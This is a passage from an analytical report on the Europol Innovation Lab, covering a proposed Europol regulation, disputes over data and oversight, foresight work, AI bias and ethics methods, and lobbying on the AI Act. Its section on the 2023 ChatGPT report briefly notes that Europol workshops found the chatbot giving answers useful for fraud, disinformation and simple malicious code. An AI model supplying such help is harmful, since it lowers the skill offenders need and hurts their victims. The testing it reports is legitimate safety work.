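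Europol would also gain a legal basis for hosting AI applications and for tools that process lawfully obtained encrypted data. It could use AI regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings under the EU's AI Act where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *New Europol Regulation*, national police would get the new tools directly through a "European Police Shared Data Space", where they could also analyse data together with Europol.

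It is less clear how far the proposal would reopen EU research money to Europol. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) argues that Europol would gain access to funds such as Horizon Europe, with a budget of €175 billion for 2028 to 2034. The Commission's more cautious memorandum mentions participation in work paid for by the Competitiveness Fund, but on the research programme it refers only to helping the Commission with planning. It also promises safeguards against conflicts of interest.

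The Commission estimates the additional cost to the EU at about €1.05 billion. Most of this would fall under the next long-term budget, so that part is provisional. The sum covers Europol's data systems and operational support as well as innovation.

The Commission left technology development out of its impact assessment, saying it already had broad support. This is a weak reason for leaving out such a large expansion, because people can agree that Europol should develop more tools and still disagree about cost or safeguards. The memorandum also reports a "positive opinion" on the assessment from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality control body. But the Board had rated the draft "positive with reservations" (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2026), and the Commission revised it afterwards.

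### The dispute over data

The fiercest objections concern the data Europol would be allowed to hold. At present, it normally has to establish whether a person in a dataset is, for example, a suspect, a victim or a witness. It may keep uncategorised data for up to 18 months while it checks, or up to 36 months in justified cases. A separate exception covers data for specific criminal investigations.

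The Commission regards these rules as a serious bottleneck. Police now seize phones and servers full of unsorted material, and may only learn later how a person is connected to a crime. One member state reported that a Europol analyst needs three working days to process a single phone, and that a large investigation can involve 100 phones from one country alone.

The Commission's figures show that the problem affects few deliveries of data. In 2024, Europol accepted 597 contributions from member states without the required categories, or 0.71 per cent of the total. A single contribution can contain a huge amount of material, so the percentage is a poor measure of the work involved. It does suggest that the difficulty is concentrated in large investigations, which would favour a targeted exception over a new general rule.

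Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, objects that Europol could go "fishing for data" on people with no link to an investigation and decide later whether the information is useful. It also criticises the Commission for treating safeguards as administrative burdens. The Commission had already said that it is adding no new categories of personal data and no new purposes. That assurance is limited, because the proposal would explicitly allow data on people outside the existing categories. Europol would have to keep such data separate, inform its data protection officer and delete them once they had served their purpose.

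The change matters for the Lab because Europol is allowed to process data for research. If Europol holds information about more people, the Lab could have more material for training AI. The body that supplied the data would still control how Europol uses it.

Critics also doubt that supervision would keep up. In a July 2026 statement on EDRi's website, *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, the Protect Not Surveil coalition criticised the exception for urgent cases and said that Europol could go ahead if the EDPS did not give an opinion within two months. The coalition also said that the proposal would shift some oversight to Europol's own data protection officer, and that this officer lacks independence and powers. Bellaert, in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, argues that the Commission is extending Europol's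 powers without closing existing gaps in accountability.

Statewatch connects this to an investigation published in May 2026, in which former Europol officials told journalists that the agency had run "shadow systems" outside its main IT environment for years. The legal organisation Front-LEX has filed a complaint asking the EDPS to ban these systems. The allegations are relevant to how far outsiders will trust Europol to police itself, although they are not about the Lab's sandbox.

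In Opinion 18/2026 of 11 August, the EDPS called for robust safeguards and real oversight, as Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reported. Its Opinion 17/2026 covers a companion proposal on data protection at the JHA agencies. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, summarised that opinion in *A coherent data protection framework for EU Justice and Home Affairs agencies* (2026), under a headline on the need for stronger supervision and enforcement. Agence Europe reported that the EDPS also had concerns about the previous reform when it appeared in the Official Journal in June 2022.

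The European Commission's proposal was on the agenda of the Council's police working party on 9 July 2026. A day later, *New Europol Regulation* (2026), from the legislative tracker BILL, showed it at first reading in the Council. Until Parliament and Council agree on a new law, the Lab has to work under the 2022 rules.

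## How does the Lab monitor emerging technology, and what comes of it?

The Lab's Observatory began monitoring new technology in 2020, two years before the reform of the Europol Regulation made such monitoring a legal duty. It assesses the risks, threats and opportunities for police by considering how both criminals and investigators could use a technology.

In its November 2020 update to COSI, Europol listed three main partners besides the member states: the JRC, Interpol's Innovation Centre, and Europol's own Strategic Analysis Unit. Core Groups can also work for the Observatory, in which case the volunteering countries produce a foresight study instead of a tool.

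### Scanning, monitoring and foresight

Scanning is a broad search for technologies that could matter to police but have not yet had much attention. Monitoring means following a particular technology as it develops and spreads. Foresight means considering several plausible futures and asking what police would need in each.

The Observatory holds meetings called TechWatch Forums to scan for emerging technology. In September 2023, Europol told its Management Board that these forums and the Observatory's foresight events had covered disinformation, the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), quantum technologies and weaknesses in biometric systems in 2022 and early 2023. The Lab's Industry and Research Days also help with scanning, and according to ENACT, those in February 2025 included biometrics and tools for gathering intelligence from private online channels.

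Monitoring leads to written assessments. For foresight, the Observatory runs workshops with Europol's operational experts. In 2023 the Lab wanted to buy professional software for this work and strengthen its links with the JRC and universities.

The JRC has done similar work in *A technology foresight exercise to support further EU policy development*, which covers AI, advanced sensing, blockchain and drones. The paper concludes that these technologies could help the police and protect critical infrastructure, but that criminals could also misuse them.

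Europol wants the results to influence its own planning. For example, the Lab planned to contribute its findings on quantum computing to a review of Europol's IT systems, because a powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. The Lab also planned to use foresight to help set research priorities for Horizon Europe.

### From position papers to public reports

Some of the Observatory's first products were for policymakers in Brussels. In 2020 the Lab wrote a position paper on the Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a consultation document that preceded the AI Act. It wrote another on a Commission study of EU data spaces, focusing on the idea of pooling operational police data to develop and test AI. With other Europol units, it also drafted an intelligence report on contact tracing apps, which governments introduced during the pandemic.

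Longer technology reports followed. *Facing Reality?* covered deepfakes, *Policing in the Metaverse* covered virtual worlds, and a March 2023 report covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### The 2023 report on large language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Lab held workshops with Europol specialists in operational analysis, organised crime, cybercrime, counter-terrorism and IT. They tried out criminal and police uses on the public version, which ran on GPT-3.5. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Lab checked the criminal uses again. All of them still worked, and some answers were more advanced, according to Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 27 March.

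Europol singled out three areas of crime: fraud and social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or information), disinformation, and cybercrime (MIA's *Europol issues warning on criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023)). It also said that an offender could use ChatGPT to learn about burglary, terrorism and child sexual abuse.

Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT provided was already on the internet, but the tool reduced the time and skill an offender needed. Someone who knew nothing about a subject could ask one question after another instead of searching and reading. Fraudsters with poor English could write convincing emails without the mistakes that used to give them away, and people who could not program could produce simple malicious code.

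The workshops showed that the model would give such answers, but they could not show how many offenders were using them or whether the answers made crimes more likely to succeed.

Europol also wrote a longer version for police only. It gave no reason in the public report, but detailed examples of criminal use would have been useful to offenders too. HSToday, a US news site on homeland security, described the public version as the first "Tech Watch Flash" report and said its goals included raising awareness and opening a dialogue with AI companies about better safeguards.

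The report was a quick response to public interest, and parts of it look rushed. One box gives ChatGPT's definitions of terms such as "neural networks" and "deep learning", although Europol warns on the next page that the chatbot's answers often sound plausible but are wrong.

Europol recommended that officers learn to use language models and to check their output for errors and bias. It also suggested that police forces explore models trained on their own data, with safeguards for confidentiality and fundamental rights.

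On 4 May 2023 Europol had the ChatGPT report circulated to national delegations in the Council, including those in COSI and in groups dealing with policing, cyber issues and telecommunications. The Lab later told the Management Board that its technology reports had led to "a range of practical follow-up actions". It had contributed to two strategic analysis reports, held foresight workshops for operational staff and advised subject experts within Europol. These are mostly further analyses and meetings, and Europol did not link any of them specifically to the ChatGPT report.

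### The Lab's more recent work on AI

The Lab has turned much of its attention to how police themselves should use AI. In 2024 it published *AI and Policing*, its first Observatory report on the subject. The report is mainly for police forces, but it is also meant for policymakers, developers, academics and civil rights advocates, according to eucrim's *Spotlight Europol Report*.

In the foreword, Europol wrote that AI "promises to revolutionise" the analysis of complex data, and named data privacy and the integrity of AI-driven decisions as weak points. NUP's *The Future of Policing* (2026), an academic summary from Cyprus, lists more efficient investigations, crime prevention and better awareness of unfolding situations among the benefits.

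A practical guide to bias in AI followed in 2025. In a press release of 27 June, *Understanding and mitigating bias to harness AI responsibly* (2025), Europol called AI "a strong asset for law enforcement" if police deploy it responsibly. The guide explains how to find and reduce bias and is based on the principles of the AI Act, according to *How to avoid artificial intelligence bias in policing* (2025) on Notes de Seguretat, the Catalan interior department's blog.

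One recommendation, reproduced by the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería, is to standardise fairness metrics across an organisation. These metrics compare, for instance, how often a system makes mistakes about different groups of people. A system can do well on one metric and badly on another, so a common standard makes it harder for a unit to pick whichever result looks best.

The Lab's report of 8 December 2025, *The Unmanned Future(s)*, covers drones and robots. In *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, Riehle (2026) links the report to the war in Ukraine and other recent conflicts, which have sped up the development of such machines. The Lab found a significant gap between the threat and the capacity to protect against it, in regulation, training, data sharing and infrastructure as well as technology, eucrim reported. The Lab also saw technical limits to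 what robots can do for police and called for more transparency about their use, according to heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting*.

In 2026 Europol covered the criminal use of AI in its broader threat reports, which are not the Lab's own work. *IOCTA 2026* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the annual cybercrime assessment of 28 April, whose title mentions AI, encryption and proxies (intermediate servers that can hide where internet traffic comes from).

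### The three strategic groups

The EuCB has three strategic groups, which the Observatory helped to set up and manage. Unlike the Core Groups, they discuss broader questions and draw up common methods or positions.

- The group on AI brings together police experts on the subject and has taken part in discussions on the AI Act.
- The group on horizon scanning and foresight, which Europol co-chairs, has created a scanning function and delivered a standard foresight method for EU police.
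- The group on technology and ethics has developed a method for assessing new technology and a first version of an ethics manifesto for police.

A strategic group sets its own goals and timetable. According to the EuCB's terms of reference, as described in Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure*, the Lab must join every group and provides services such as a secretariat and project management.

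### A method for assessing technology

The ethics group dates from 2021. By early 2025, its members came from Australia, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden and the UK. It presented its method to the EuCB in March 2024, and Europol published a revised version on 20 February 2025, according to Riehle (2025) in *Ethical Decision-Making When Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement*.

The group drew on the work of hospital ethics committees, among other sources. It also surveyed European police organisations about their values and chose four central ones: transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. A police force can use other values if they suit the case better.

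Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) has five worked examples. In one of them, a police force is thinking of buying software that searches recorded CCTV footage for objects, vehicles or people matching a description. It does not include facial recognition. The force would go through seven steps:

1. Describe the moral problem. The software could help to find a missing child quickly, but it could also lead to wide monitoring of how people behave in public.
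2. Collect the facts. Officers currently search hours of footage by hand. They would still check every match, and the force has approved a data protection impact assessment. The supplier has not provided any information on accuracy.
3. List the people affected and their interests. Here they are the police, the general public, civil liberties groups, and victims of crime or relatives of missing people.
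4. Choose the most important values, usually three to five. The group chose public safety, privacy and transparency.
5. Work out the options. The force could continue by hand, introduce the software without consulting the public, consult first and then use it in any investigation, or consult first and limit it to defined uses that a senior officer approves.
6. Test the options. Would the use always be appropriate in similar conditions? Does it serve the people concerned, and not only other goals? Would the public accept it? Does the force have the skills and resources to take responsibility? If any answer is no, the force has to reject or change the option. It then compares the likely consequences of the options that pass.
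7. Summarise the reasoning so that others can follow and criticise it.

The group chose the limited version after public consultation, assuming that most people supported the technology. It concluded that this option passed the test in step 6, but it gave a clear yes only to the question about serving the people concerned. It found public acceptance "difficult to assess", and whether the force could take responsibility depended on the software's accuracy, which was unknown. The group suggested a trial if the supplier would not provide accuracy figures. Under a stricter reading of the method, the trial would have come before the decision.

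The method can also lead the group to reject or limit a proposal. The group rejected automated searches for stolen power tools on online marketplaces because they would break the websites' terms of service. It accepted a chatbot that detects possible child abuse in online conversations, but only in a limited version that requires a large age difference between the people chatting.

The group did not have its examples legally checked, and a police force has to determine whether a technology is lawful before using the method. The method seems to have taken on a bigger role inside Europol. The agency's fundamental rights officer wrote in several opinions that no tools existed for assessing the effect of AI on fundamental rights, and that his approach was "inspired by" a document from the ethics group. Computer Weekly obtained the opinions, which are not binding, and reported on them in *Hungry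 for data*. Because fundamental rights are law, a method that assumes a technology is lawful is a weak substitute for a fundamental rights assessment.

### Describing technology and speaking for the police

The Lab explains technology to policymakers, encourages police to adopt it, and supports an AI group that has tried to influence the law on AI. In its 2023 progress report, Europol wrote that the group had aimed at "being the voice of EU law enforcement" in discussions on the AI Act. The Lab's own priorities for 2024 and 2025 included policy discussions on the act.

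Police have good reasons to take part. Lawmakers need to know how a rule would affect investigations, and the forces of 27 countries cannot easily give them a single answer. Technical experts can also point out definitions in a draft law that would cover harmless tools by mistake. The ethics group thought its method could also help legislators see the concerns involved in balancing freedom and security.

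But Europol also had its own interest in the rules it was advising on, because the Lab expected the AI Act to apply to several of the agency's existing and future systems. An internal plan from 2023 listed 25 potential AI models, according to Computer Weekly.

Computer Weekly also reports that Europol officials urged the Commission in 2022 to ensure all police forces could use AI in investigations, and to avoid limits in the AI Act. According to minutes of a meeting that year, Europol said that "all data is useful and should be passed to law enforcement". The article attributes these views to Europol officials, not specifically to the Lab. Europol replied that it stays impartial towards the parties it deals with and that transparency guides its cooperation.

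Statewatch objects mainly to the lack of democratic scrutiny. It had to file an access request to get the EuCB's terms of reference, which describe the strategic groups as a forum "to express a law enforcement position". In its 2023 progress report, Europol did not say what positions the AI group had taken or whether lawmakers had changed anything as a result. Without that information, outsiders cannot compare what the Lab writes about a technology with what the group wanted the law to allow.

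Statewatch also doubts that technical work on bias can solve the underlying problem. It cites the scholars Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, who argue that "debiasing" turns complex social problems into design questions. Statewatch was writing about presentations to the Hub's AI cluster, but the same objection applies to the Lab's bias guide. A system could make equally few mistakes about every group and still send officers mainly to districts they already watch closely. Testing for bias is still worthwhile because it can reveal a system that wrongly identifies some groups more often than others, but it cannot settle whether police should use the system at all.

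### Were the forecasts right?

There appears to be no public evaluation of whether the Observatory's forecasts were accurate or changed any decisions. A December 2025 Council of the EU document on the 2022 reform covers broader objectives, such as enabling member states to use new technologies.

In its work programme for 2026, Europol (2025) aims for two research projects in the sandbox, 45 tools in the Tool Repository and 20 requests from member states for support with those tools. It also promises regular foresight reports and "a substantiated overview" of emerging technologies, but sets no target for their accuracy or use. Europol invites readers of its cybercrime assessment, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), to fill in a short survey, which could show whether they found the report useful but not whether its predictions came true.

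The accuracy of Europol's 2023 report on language models is hard to judge. Europol wrote that "dark LLMs", chatbots without safeguards, "may become a key criminal business model of the future", but gave no date or probability. It also expected AI to let criminals work faster and on a larger scale. *The blueprint of criminal opportunism*, Europol's later report on the EU's most threatening criminal networks, describes them as using AI to expand their operations while reducing risk. This gives the broader forecast some support, but Europol made both assessments and designed neither to test the other.

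The Lab's choice of subjects is also worth checking. It covered the metaverse in a report and at the TechWatch Forums, but the four subjects it planned to assess in depth in 2024 and 2025 were quantum technologies, biometric vulnerabilities, AI and encryption. It continued to experiment with virtual environments. The Lab may have learned enough from the first report, or it may have followed public interest in the metaverse and moved on when that interest faded.
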